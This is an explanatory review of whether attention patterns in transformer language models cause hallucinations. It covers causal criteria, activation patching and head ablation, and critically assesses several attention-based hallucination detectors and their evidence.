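# Do attention dynamics cause hallucinations in language models? Detection signals, head ablation and norm regularisation

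## What it means for attention to cause a hallucination

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it is fluent but false, or when the document or image that the user supplied does not support it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of stacked layers that each contain a set of attention heads. An attention head gives more weight to some earlier tokens than others and copies a transformed mixture of them to the position where the model is about to write. When a model gets a fact wrong, a natural suspicion is that the heads gave weight to the wrong tokens or copied too little information from the right ones.

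Several measurements of attention predict hallucinations, and they can be used for detection whether or not attention is a cause. But engineers can hope to reduce hallucinations by changing attention only if it helps cause them.

### Kinds of hallucination

Three kinds of hallucination come up repeatedly in research on attention. In wrong recall, the model relies only on its training and gets a fact wrong, such as the birthplace of a minor footballer. In departure from a supplied text, the model is given a document and writes something that the document contradicts or does not contain. The third kind occurs in models that take images as well as text, when the model describes something that is not in the image, such as a fork beside a plate.

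Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reserve the term for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input. On their definition, a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but not hallucinating. If a user supplies a document placing the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place, Bang and colleagues count the answer "Paris" as a hallucination even though it is true. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a wider scheme that covers errors of fact as well as unfaithfulness to the input. If a hallucination is any fluent output that is false or unsupported, both the Tokyo answer and the Paris answer qualify.

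The kinds of hallucination matter here because each involves a different use of attention. When a model reports what a document contains, its attention heads must read from the document's tokens. When it describes a photograph, they must read from the tokens that encode the image. When it recalls a birthplace with no document in the conversation, they have only the question to read from. The fact must come from the model's trained parameters, so a head that copies from documents cannot explain a wrong answer.

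Other ways of dividing hallucinations cut across this one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become right when the question is rephrased with the same meaning from wrong answers that recur under every phrasing. In the first case, the model evidently had access to the knowledge. Many benchmarks don't record these distinctions, and *Mycelium* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no label merges quite different failures. A correlation between attention and such a label is therefore an average over wrong answers that may otherwise have nothing in common.

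### What an attention head computes

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every head and every feed-forward block (the other main component of a layer) adds its output. Write xᵢ for the version of this vector that a head receives at position i. Three learned matrices turn it into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head then compares the query at position i with the key of every token j up to that point:

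aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query, and the sum over m runs over the same tokens as j. This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The number aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share of the head's reading that goes to token j. Next the head takes the weighted sum of the values:

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

An output projection, the matrix W, converts this sum into the head output, and the residual stream rᵢ receives the outputs of all the heads in the layer:

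oᵢ = zᵢW

rᵢ ← rᵢ + (the sum of oᵢ over all heads)

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) explains that, in software, the layer concatenates the heads' zᵢ vectors and applies one large projection matrix to the result. W in the formula is one head's slice of that matrix.

A small example shows how little the weights settle. Take two tokens with scaled query-key scores of 1.10 and 0. Since exp(1.10) is about 3 and exp(0) is 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Let three heads share exactly these weights and differ only in their values, which the table gives after the output projection. (The projection is linear, so projecting first and summing afterwards comes to the same thing.)

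| Head | Token 1, projected value | Token 2, projected value | Head output | Length of head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (3, 1) | 3.16 |
| B | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 |
| C | (−4, 0) | (0, 4) | (−3, 1) | 3.16 |

Suppose the first coordinate of the residual stream is the model's score for writing "Paris", the second is its score for "Rome", and the stream is at (1, 2) before any head acts. Rome leads by 1. Head A alone would move the stream to (4, 3), and the model would write "Paris". Head B alone would move it to (1.3, 2.1), and Rome would still lead. Head C alone would move it to (−2, 3), putting Rome ahead by 5.

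Suppose three attention heads, A, B and C, have identical attention weights. The outputs of A and B point in the same direction, but the norm (length) of A's output is ten times that of B's. The outputs of A and C have the same norm but push the answer in opposite directions. Weight, norm and direction are therefore separate quantities, and the claim that attention causes hallucinations is incomplete unless it specifies which of them is responsible.

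It also matters whether a study reports the norm of a head's output, a layer's summed output or a single token's contribution. If heads A and C sit in the same layer, their outputs add up to (0, 2), so the norm of the layer's summed output is 2, smaller than the norm of either head. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of each token's weighted contribution. In head A those lengths are 3 and 1. The paper studied BERT, an early transformer that Google released in 2018, in which the markers that separate passages draw very large attention weights. The projected values of those markers were short, so the markers contributed little. For these markers, the rank correlation between attention weight and value length was −0.69. BERT is an old model, but a token's contribution in newer transformers still depends on both its attention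 weight and the length of its projected value.

### Defining a driver by intervention

One family of philosophical theories treats causes, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". That idea suits neural networks unusually well, since researchers can reach into a running model and set an internal quantity to any value they like. A driver of hallucination is a component or quantity whose alteration, with the rest held fixed, changes how often the model hallucinates. In the notation of causal inference, with H for a hallucination and A for some attention quantity, A is a driver if

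P(H | do(A = a)) ≠ P(H | do(A = a′))

for some pair of values a and a′. The "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes, as opposed to one that the experimenter waits to observe. "The rest held fixed" covers the prompt, the model's parameters and everything computed before the altered point. Whatever comes after must be free to respond, or no effect could ever reach the answer. Rewording a prompt so that attention shifts does not qualify, because the new wording changes a great deal besides attention.

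Observing attention alone cannot show that it causes a hallucination. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that they could swap a model's attention weights for drastically different ones and still get the same predictions, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

### Four structures behind one correlation

Suppose a researcher splits a set of questions in half according to how strongly a certain head attends to the name in the question. The model hallucinates on 50% of the low-attention questions and 20% of the high-attention ones, or 35% overall. At least four causal arrangements would produce these figures. They would lead to different hallucination rates if the researcher forced the attention to be high on every question without changing the questions themselves.

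Attention may cause the error. In that case, the head fails to attend to the name, so the relevant facts never reach the position where the model generates its answer, and the model produces something plausible instead. If this is the whole explanation, increasing the head's attention to the name should reduce the overall hallucination rate to 20%.

An error that is already forming may change attention. Earlier layers may already have computed a wrong answer before the head attends to anything. In a longer answer, the model may already have written the wrong word, and it can attend to that word when generating everything that follows. Forcing attention up at that stage might change the rest of the paragraph, but it would not correct the original mistake or lower the 35% rate of such mistakes.

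A common cause may change both attention and the hallucination rate. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) also uses, is the barometer: falling air pressure causes both the drop in mercury and the storm that follows, so holding up the mercury does not stop the storm. For a language model, the common cause might be a misleading prompt or an unfamiliar name. Suppose that half the questions concern unfamiliar people and that attention has no influence on hallucination. Attention is low on 80% of the unfamiliar questions and 20% of the familiar ones, and the model hallucinates on 60% of the unfamiliar questions and 10% of the familiar ones. The hallucination rate is then 50% when attention is low and 20% when it is high, exactly the observed rates. Yet among the unfamiliar questions, the rate is 60% whether attention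 is high or low. In the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's terms, familiarity "screens off" attention from error. Forcing attention up therefore leaves the overall rate at 35%.

Finally, the link may come from how researchers collected or labelled the data. If they pool two tasks, one of which has both lower attention and more errors, the pooled data can show a correlation that neither task shows alone. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which knowing only the task did almost as well as a detector. Labelling can also create a correlation. If a grader is harsher on long answers, hallucination labels will correlate with anything that varies with length. Here too, forcing attention up leaves the hallucination rate at 35%, and a test set assembled differently may show no correlation.

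The intervention can show whether attention is a cause, but it cannot distinguish among the other three explanations. To do that, a researcher needs to check whether the attention changed before or after the error took shape, and whether the correlation holds among equally familiar names and within a single task. A mixture of explanations is also likely. A fall from 35% to 28%, for example, would suggest that attention's causal effect accounts for part of the correlation and something else accounts for the rest.

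In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found some directions in the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 models that respond almost only to names the model can recall facts about, and others that respond almost only to names it cannot. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the smaller model refuse nearly every question in their test. Adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly rarer, and in one example the model invented an answer about a basketball player who does not exist. Attention heads that fetch facts about a name also attended to it less when the "unknown" direction was added and more when the "known" one was.

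Recognition therefore influences both attention and the choice between refusing and inventing an answer. It could affect that choice through attention, or by a separate route, with the attention shift as a side effect. Ferrando and colleagues steered the recognition directions but did not set the attention weights directly, so their results don't show which is right. Another difficulty is that high attention to a name goes with knowing the answer across ordinary questions, but with making one up when recognition is artificially induced.

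### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

An attention pattern that causes hallucinations may explain only part of an error. A pattern is necessary for a hallucination if undoing it on the same prompt makes the hallucination disappear, and sufficient if imposing it on a run that would have been correct makes the model hallucinate. Many causes will probably be neither. If altering a head lowers the hallucination rate from 35% to 30%, the head is a contributing cause, one of several factors that make errors more likely.

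Activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another, can test for sufficiency or necessity, depending on the direction of the copy. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying from a good run into a bad one shows whether the activation is sufficient to restore the good behaviour, while copying from a bad run into a good one shows whether the activation is necessary for it. They apply these terms to the correct answer, so the terms swap when we want to explain an error. For example, if restoring one head's output is sufficient to bring back the correct answer, then that head's faulty output was necessary for the wrong one.

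The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can copy a date out of a document, spoiling one leaves the answer correct because the other still copies the date. A researcher who spoils heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. But in a run where both have failed, repairing either one fixes the answer. The opposite happens when one head must find the right sentence before the other can copy the date. Spoiling either head then makes the answer wrong, but if both have failed, repairing only one doesn't fix it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these arrangements as OR gates and AND gates, and both occur in real transformers.

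Some models contain backup heads, which do little until another head is disabled and then replace part of its contribution. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, compensation replaced about 70% of what the disabled component had contributed, so the measured effect was only the remaining 30%. A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head was unimportant.

### The ladder of claims

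Huang's audit of head ablation (the practice of replacing a head's output while the model runs) arranges causal claims about heads in five steps, from weakest to strongest. Applied to attention and hallucination, they look like this:

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Some attention measurement differs, on average, between hallucinations and correct answers |
| Decodability | A classifier with access only to the measurement can tell hallucinations from correct answers on new examples |
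| Intervention effect | Altering the attention quantity changes the hallucination rate on the same inputs |
| Specific causal contribution | The change is larger than comparable heads produce under the same alteration, and larger than the effect on unrelated tasks |
| Mechanistic role | A tested account of what the head reads, what it writes, and how later components turn that into the wrong answer |

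Being able to decode a behaviour from a model's activations is no stronger evidence of causation than a correlation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability methods by Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals, and places decodability at the lowest level, association. Its running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. Even if a layer's activations predict refusal, that layer may not compute it, since an earlier layer could be producing both the activations and the behaviour.

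An intervention effect is a real advance, but a large enough disturbance almost anywhere in a model will change its answers. The experiment therefore needs a matched control, which applies the same alteration to comparable components that nobody suspected. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) pairs each inference with a control at the same site and by the same procedure, and also checks the actual size of the edits.

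An edit can also change a model's behaviour without showing which direction the model normally relies on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the apparently correct direction changed a model's behaviour as expected, but activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace changed it just as well. Lin and Liu list the assumptions behind a patching result, including that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway. They checked ten interpretability papers for a dedicated statement of such assumptions and found none, but the sample was too small and hand-picked to estimate how common this omission is in the field.

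Claiming that a component has a mechanistic role requires agreement between several kinds of experiment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires that patching restore the behaviour, that ablation destroy it, that a simpler replacement circuit preserve it, and that the effect carry over to held-out examples. Suppose a head is suspected of causing date errors. Patching in its output from a run with the correct date should fix the date in a run that got it wrong, and removing the head should cause an error in a run that got the date right. A simpler substitute should be able to do the head's job, and all of these results should hold on documents that were not used to identify the head.

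## Studies that detect hallucinations from attention

Researchers build these detectors without changing the language model. They record its attention while it answers a set of questions, then reduce the record to a few numbers for each answer. A person, a string-matching rule or another language model marks each answer right or wrong. In many studies, a small classifier called a probe learns from part of the data how to combine the numbers. The researchers then check how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones.

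The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Most of the detectors below score between 0.7 and 0.9, but their designers disagree about what attention looks like when a model is wrong.

### Attention to the context

The lookback ratio measures how much of a head's attention goes to the supplied text rather than to the model's own words. Chuang and colleagues used it in 2024 in a detector named Lookback Lens. In its simplest form, for one head at one position,

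lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

where C is the total attention weight on the context and G is the total weight on the answer so far. If a head puts 0.6 of its weight on a news article and 0.4 on the summary it is helping to write, its ratio is 0.6.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, trained classifiers on this ratio alone. (Their formula counts attention to all "previous tokens", which literally includes the model's own words, so the exact quantity is a little uncertain.) When Llama-2-7B summarised news articles, the classifier recognised 77% of the hallucinated summaries and 84% of the faithful ones. On HaluEval, a benchmark they used for factual errors, it recognised 75% of the hallucinations and 74% of the factual answers.

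The classifier may have worked on the summaries because the model attended less to the article when it hallucinated, as one would expect if it had stopped relying on the article. On HaluEval, however, the ratios for factual and hallucinated answers largely overlapped, so the classifier presumably used a combination of heads rather than a general drop in attention to the context. Neither classifier transferred to the other dataset. The one trained on summaries was right on only 54% of HaluEval, and the one trained on HaluEval was right on 57% of the summaries.

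Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, found a similar drop. They scored detectors by prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average answer quality improves after discarding the answers the detector rates least reliable. Random discarding scores 0 and ideal discarding scores 1. On Llama-3.1 8B, Lookback Lens averaged 0.495 across ten datasets when trained on the dataset being tested and 0.166 when trained only on the others.

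### Attention to the preceding token

Vazhentsev and colleagues' detector, RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), needs no labelled examples. It is based on the behaviour of attention heads that usually attend strongly to the token just before the one being written. In one such head, this attention fell sharply when Llama-3.1 8B wrote "falcon" in answer to a question about what Henry VIII holds in a portrait. The reference answer is gloves and a dagger.

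In each layer, RAUQ selects the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token, aᵢ,ᵢ₋₁. It then computes a confidence c for each token of the answer:

c₁ = p₁

cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ,ᵢ₋₁ cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, and α is a constant, 0.2 for models without instruction training. Suppose the model gives a token probability 0.9 and the previous token had confidence 0.8. If the head's attention weight on the previous token is 0.5, the new confidence is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence drops to about 0.24, even though the token's probability is still 0.9. The layer's uncertainty is the average of −log cᵢ over the answer, and the final score is the highest uncertainty among the middle third of the layers.

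Across question answering, summarisation and translation with four models, RAUQ's mean AUROC was 0.716, against 0.710 for perplexity, an old measure that uses only the token probabilities. The gap was wider on the rejection ratio, where RAUQ scored 0.413 and perplexity 0.370 with Llama-3.1 8B. Most of RAUQ's performance comes from the token probabilities, though attention also contributes. Removing the attention weight from the formula lowered RAUQ's score to 0.330, but a score that used only the attention weights of the selected heads reached 0.144.

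Vazhentsev and colleagues call the selected heads "uncertainty-aware", but the researchers chose them for habitually attending to the preceding token, without considering errors. The signal also isn't specific to attention weights, since replacing them with gradient-based importance scores for the layer's output projection lowered the average rejection ratio over seven datasets only from 0.444 to 0.440.

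They propose that the drop occurs because a hallucinating model falls back on general expectations about what usually comes next, which shifts attention away from the preceding token. If so, the drop is a consequence of the hallucination, not its cause, and forcing the weight back up would not supply the missing fact.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, changed which tokens RAUQ measures attention to. One variant averages a head's attention over the input, and another over every earlier token. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves, where the right response is to notice the contradiction. Both variants scored an AUROC of 0.722, against 0.709 for the original RAUQ and 0.504 for perplexity.

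A head's attention weights add up to 1, so their average over all earlier tokens is almost exactly 1 divided by the number of tokens, regardless of how the head distributes its attention. In a long passage that average is close to zero, and RAUQ's formula then reduces to the token probabilities plus a term that grows with the length of the answer. Where the model attended therefore can't explain the success of the variant that averages over all earlier tokens. The input-only variant scored the same to three decimal places, so these results are not good evidence that the model failed to attend to the passage.

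### Attention as a graph

Another group of detectors treats the attention map as a network, with tokens as points and attention weights as the strengths of the links between them. TOHA compares the answer's part of the network with the prompt's part. LapEigvals summarises the network by the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix built from the link strengths. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) looks for bottlenecks, where information from many tokens has to pass through a single token.

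Their starting point is Forman–Ricci curvature, which gives each link between tokens u and v a score of the form

curvature(u, v) = d(u) + d(v) − penalty

where d(u) is the total strength of the links leaving u, and the penalty depends on the neighbouring links. Negative values are supposed to mark bottlenecks. The penalty is expensive to compute, so the detector uses two cheaper quantities. One is d(u) + d(v), which the researchers call outgoingness. The other is the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its attention widely. For each head, a linear probe receives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of outgoingness together with the entropy.

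Jalilifard and colleagues tested the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B with two sets of factual questions, TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, and used GPT-4 to label the answers. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.85, and it beat LapEigvals in 15 of 16 comparisons. In a manual check of 100 prompts, GPT-4's labels were 87% to 92% accurate, depending on the model.

The bottleneck explanation fits these results less well than the AUROCs suggest. In Llama, hallucinated answers had higher outgoingness and higher entropy than correct ones. By Jalilifard and colleagues' reasoning, higher entropy goes with a smaller penalty, so both differences should have raised the curvature. Yet in the last five layers, the curvature of hallucinated answers was lower in most heads. At least one step in the reasoning from "bottleneck" to the quantities in the probe must therefore be wrong. The penalty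 also sums over neighbouring tokens, so it can grow simply because a response is longer. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot separate impaired context sharing from a gap in the model's knowledge. Such a gap could cause both the odd attention and the wrong answer.

### Attention beside what the layer writes

All these measures use attention weights, which leave out what a head copies and how strongly it writes it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, tried to bring in the effect on the residual stream. For token i, they take the change that a whole layer makes to the residual stream, Δxᵢ, and measure how far it points towards the hidden state xⱼ of each token in the context:

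pᵢⱼ = Δxᵢ · xⱼ / ‖xⱼ‖

A softmax turns these projections into a distribution over tokens. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of difference, between that distribution and the layer's attention, averaged over its heads. Zhang and colleagues take a small score as a sign that attention drove the layer's update, and a large score as a sign that the feed-forward block did.

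A small neural network given one score per layer reached AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84 on four datasets with Gemma-2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. In the layer-by-layer test on HaluEval, the best single layer was layer 11, with an AUROC of 0.77.

The detector works, but the interpretation of the ICR score is doubtful. The value matrix and the output projection can turn a token's hidden state in any direction before a head adds it to the residual stream. A head could therefore produce a layer's entire update while attending almost entirely to one token, and the update could still point in a very different direction from that token's hidden state. The ICR score would then be large, and the update would be wrongly attributed to the feed-forward block.

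Norm Voting chooses among several candidate answers using the norms, or lengths, of selected heads' outputs. This can make the answer a user sees more accurate, but it doesn't change how the model computes the candidates. A head's norm also doesn't indicate which answer the head's output supports, as in the earlier example of heads A and C.

### Concentration against a uniform distribution

The most direct claim that attention reveals uncertainty comes from van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*. The idea is to measure how far a head's attention is from being spread evenly over all the tokens it could read. If there are T tokens, even spreading gives each a weight of 1/T. Van Dijk measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the actual weight aⱼ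 and the even one:

KL = Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ / (1/T))

Dividing by 1/T is the same as multiplying by T, so the logarithm splits into two parts:

KL = Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ + log T · Σⱼ aⱼ

The first sum is −H, where H is the entropy of the attention weights. The weights add up to 1, so the second part is just log T. Hence

KL = log T − H

With four tokens and a weight of 0.25 on each, the entropy is log 4, about 1.39, and the divergence is 0. If all the weight falls on one token, the entropy is 0 and the divergence is log 4. The maximum rises with T, so the measure depends on the number of available tokens as well as on the head's behaviour.

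The divergence also does not depend on which token receives the attention. A head that puts 0.75 of its weight on the right word gets the same score as one that puts 0.75 on the wrong word, if the rest of the pattern matches. Heads A, B and C in the earlier example all have a divergence of 0.13, though only head A would have made the model write "Paris".

Van Dijk computes the divergence for every head at every token of the answer and averages over the answer, which leaves one number per head. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty then combines them. The lasso penalty charges the probe for the size of its coefficients, so it sets many of them to zero and keeps a subset of the heads. The study used three instruction-tuned models and four datasets: TruthfulQA in multiple-choice form, general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from a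 supplied text, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. These were the AUROCs:

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These are good scores for a method that needs only one run of the model. On HotpotQA with Mistral, van Dijk's method scored 0.78, compared with 0.71 for TOHA and 0.70 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. The figures for the rival methods come from an earlier paper, not a new run. On TriviaQA with Llama, a probe that read the model's hidden states scored 0.850, slightly better than the attention probe.

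In the table, the Llama and Mistral results for TriviaQA are identical in every figure, including the accuracy, the calibration error and all the standard deviations. This looks like a copying error, so I would not count them as two independent results. The labels only mark whether an answer is correct, and wrong answers include more than hallucinations. On TruthfulQA the model writes a single letter, and on GSM8K an arithmetic error counts the same as an invented fact. Finally, van Dijk trained and tested each probe within one dataset, the setting in which Lookback Lens also looked strong.

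#### Where the signal lies

Van Dijk reports that the signal is strongest in the middle layers. The middle third of the network contained 53.5% of the heads the probe selected for Llama and 46.3% for Mistral. The pattern is less clear for Qwen, with 35.9% in the middle third and the same share in the last third. The selected heads also varied considerably between tasks, and none was selected on all four datasets.

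The second claim about location, that the signal concentrates on names and numbers, has much weaker support. Names did have a higher average divergence than other content words, and about 73% of the words in the top 1% were names. But names made up 961 of the 1,445 words analysed, or 67%. The top 1% is about 15 words, so roughly 11 were names where one would expect 10. Only five of the 1,445 words were numbers, and none of them reached the top 1%.

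A more basic problem is that this analysis compares kinds of words, not right answers with wrong ones. It shows that attention is more concentrated when a model writes a name. But a detector has to distinguish the names a model gets right from those it gets wrong, and that difference could lie in something other than how concentrated attention is.

#### Diffuse or concentrated?

Van Dijk took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence for each answer and found that wrong answers had higher values than right ones, with a larger gap at higher percentiles. This means that some attention was unusually concentrated in the wrong answers. The finding contradicts Van Dijk's initial intuition that a model with reliable knowledge concentrates its attention on informative tokens while an uncertain model spreads it out, which would give wrong answers a lower divergence.

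The paper's second hypothesis, that a hallucinating model concentrates confidently on misleading tokens, would fit this. But the KL divergence cannot test it, because it doesn't measure whether a token is misleading. And because the paper has one hypothesis for diffuse attention and another for concentrated attention, almost any result would have counted as support.

Van Dijk also tested replacing each head's average divergence with its maximum, which lowered the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795. Van Dijk concludes that the signal comes from consistent diffusion rather than isolated spikes, which seems to conflict with the claim that extreme events drive the difference. The two measurements can both be right, since a probe may give some heads positive coefficients and others negative ones, and the heads with the most extreme values needn't be the most useful for prediction. If so, there is no single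 answer to whether wrong answers involve more concentrated attention.

Other studies don't settle whether attention is more or less spread out in hallucinated outputs. Wang and colleagues found that it was more spread out, clearly on HaluEval and less clearly on news summaries. Jalilifard and colleagues found the same in Llama and Mistral, but little or no change in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. In those two models, tokens instead attended more to themselves in most heads when the answer was hallucinated.

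A detector can handle this because its probe learns new coefficients for each model. An engineer who wants to reduce hallucinations has to choose whether to make attention more or less concentrated. Van Dijk suggests penalising extreme concentration during training, but in a model whose errors are associated with diffuse attention, that would push the heads towards the same diffuse pattern.

### Removing a measurement and removing a head

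Van Dijk writes that the work "does not establish a causal relationship between specific patterns and false generations". But the paper reports "ablation experiments" on attention heads, which readers who know the term from interpretability research could easily mistake for causal tests.

Head ablation takes place while the model runs, so it may change the model's answer. Van Dijk instead used feature removal after the model had written its answers with every head working normally. Van Dijk deleted some heads' measurements from the probe's input and checked how well the probe could still sort the same answers. This can also be called "ablation", since machine-learning researchers use the word for removing any part of a system, but the part removed here belonged to the detector.

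| Measurements removed from the probe | AUROC on TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.858 |
| Top 5 heads | 0.857 |
| Top 10 heads | 0.853 |
| Top 20 heads | 0.862 |
| Top 50 heads | 0.872 |
| Early layers | 0.849 |
| Middle layers | 0.844 |
| Late layers | 0.862 |

The "top" heads are those with the largest coefficients in the probe. Removing the top 50 raised the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.872, probably because the heads are redundant. Many of them vary together, so the remaining heads carry nearly the same information, and a probe with fewer inputs may also fit less noise. The changes from removing heads or layers are small, all of them less than the gap between van Dijk's two baselines for the same model and dataset (0.858 here and 0.835 in the main experiment).

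These feature-removal results don't show what the 50 heads do in the model, and they can mislead in both directions about which heads matter to it. Suppose one head causes hallucinations by failing to fetch a fact, and 20 other heads react to its failure. Removing its measurement would leave the AUROC unchanged because the other 20 still reveal the failure, yet repairing the head would prevent errors. Now suppose another head only responds to an error made in earlier layers, and no other head responds in the same way. Removing its measurement would make the detector much worse, but switching the head off would prevent no errors.

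The AUROC fell most when van Dijk removed the middle layers' measurements. This suggests that those layers carry some information the others lack, but it doesn't show whether they produce the errors.

### Why a higher AUROC is not stronger evidence of a cause

A detector that works on new examples establishes decodability, the second claim on the ladder. A company could use it to send suspicious answers to a human or have the system decline to give them, and researchers can use the result to choose which heads to experiment on first. But improving the detector from 0.75 to 0.95 only makes it better at prediction, and a causal claim needs a different kind of evidence.

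In the earlier example of a head that attends to names, a detector that flags low attention would have an AUROC of about 0.66. The AUROC would be the same under all four causal arrangements that could explain the correlation, because it depends only on how often low attention and errors occur together.

Even a very high score doesn't rule out a common cause. If the model hallucinated on every unfamiliar name and no familiar one, and the head's attention dropped for all the unfamiliar names and only for those names, the detector would score a perfect 1. Forcing the attention back up might change nothing, because the model would still lack the facts.

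A head that causes hallucinations can still be a poor detector of them. For example, a head might fail on 2% of questions and cause a hallucination every time, while the model hallucinates on 30% of the remaining questions for unrelated reasons. A detector based on that head would have no false positives, but it would miss about 94% of the hallucinations, and its AUROC would be only 0.53. Anyone choosing heads by AUROC would overlook this one, even though repairing it would prevent some hallucinations.

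## Observational checks on whether the signal reflects something else

A detector can succeed because attention and error share a cause, such as an unfamiliar name in the question. Researchers can check for a shared cause without altering the model by comparing only cases in which the suspected cause has the same value and seeing whether attention and error are still linked. In several studies, the link weakened, disappeared or reversed.

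### Position in a caption

The best-documented case comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that these models attend more to the image when they name an object that is in it than when they name one that isn't. This fits a common explanation of such errors, that the model makes too little use of the image and relies on which words usually occur together.

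*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. The model described 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, a dataset that labels the objects in each picture, and the researchers used those labels to mark each object word as real or invented. For each object word, they averaged the attention weights on the 20 most-attended image patches, across all heads in layers 5 to 18.

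When they pooled all the words, real objects did receive more attention. But attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and invented objects tend to come late. At most positions, invented objects received as much attention as real ones in the same position, or more. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because the pooled average gives different weights to the positions for each kind of object:

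mean attention for kind y = Σₜ P(t | y) × (mean attention for kind y at position t)

Here y is either "real" or "invented", t is the position in the caption, and P(t | y) is the share of mentions with label y that occur at position t. Real objects are mostly mentioned early in the caption, where attention to the image is high whatever the model writes.

Image attention is also higher when a caption first mentions an object than when it mentions the object again. Mentions of invented objects are more often first mentions, because captions seldom return to those objects. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared first mentions only with other first mentions at the same position, the remaining difference largely disappeared.

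The next two tables use invented numbers to reproduce both steps. They include 100 mentions of each kind, and attention depends only on a mention's position and whether it is the first.

| Place in caption | Mention | Real objects | Invented objects | Image attention, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | First | 48 | 18 | 0.40 |
| Early | Repeat | 32 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Late | First | 12 | 72 | 0.20 |
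| Late | Repeat | 8 | 8 | 0.10 |

These are the resulting averages:

| Mentions compared | Real | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Early only | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Late only | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Early first mentions only | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Once we know a mention's position and whether it is the first, attention to the image doesn't help us predict whether the object is real. The first row of averages, taken alone, suggests that the model invents objects when it attends too little to the image, but the next two rows suggest the opposite.

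However, fixing the position may hide a real effect of attention. Attention to the image fades over the course of a caption for real and invented objects alike, and this fading could be why inventions become more common towards the end. Comparing words at the same position could easily miss this effect, because both words come after the same amount of fading. The HaloProbe result is strong evidence against attributing the pooled difference to a lack of attention to the image at the moment of invention, but much weaker evidence against a gradual effect over the whole caption.

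Attention is still useful for detection. Zohrabi and colleagues trained a small neural network on the attention of every head in every layer, along with the model's confidence in its words and each word's position and repetition. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.817 with position and repetition alone, and 0.935 with all the features. Dropping the confidence measures lowered this only to 0.929, so most of the gain came from attention. The network still scored 0.877 on a test set balanced so that position no longer predicted which objects were invented. Individual heads evidently carry information that is lost when averaging over heads.

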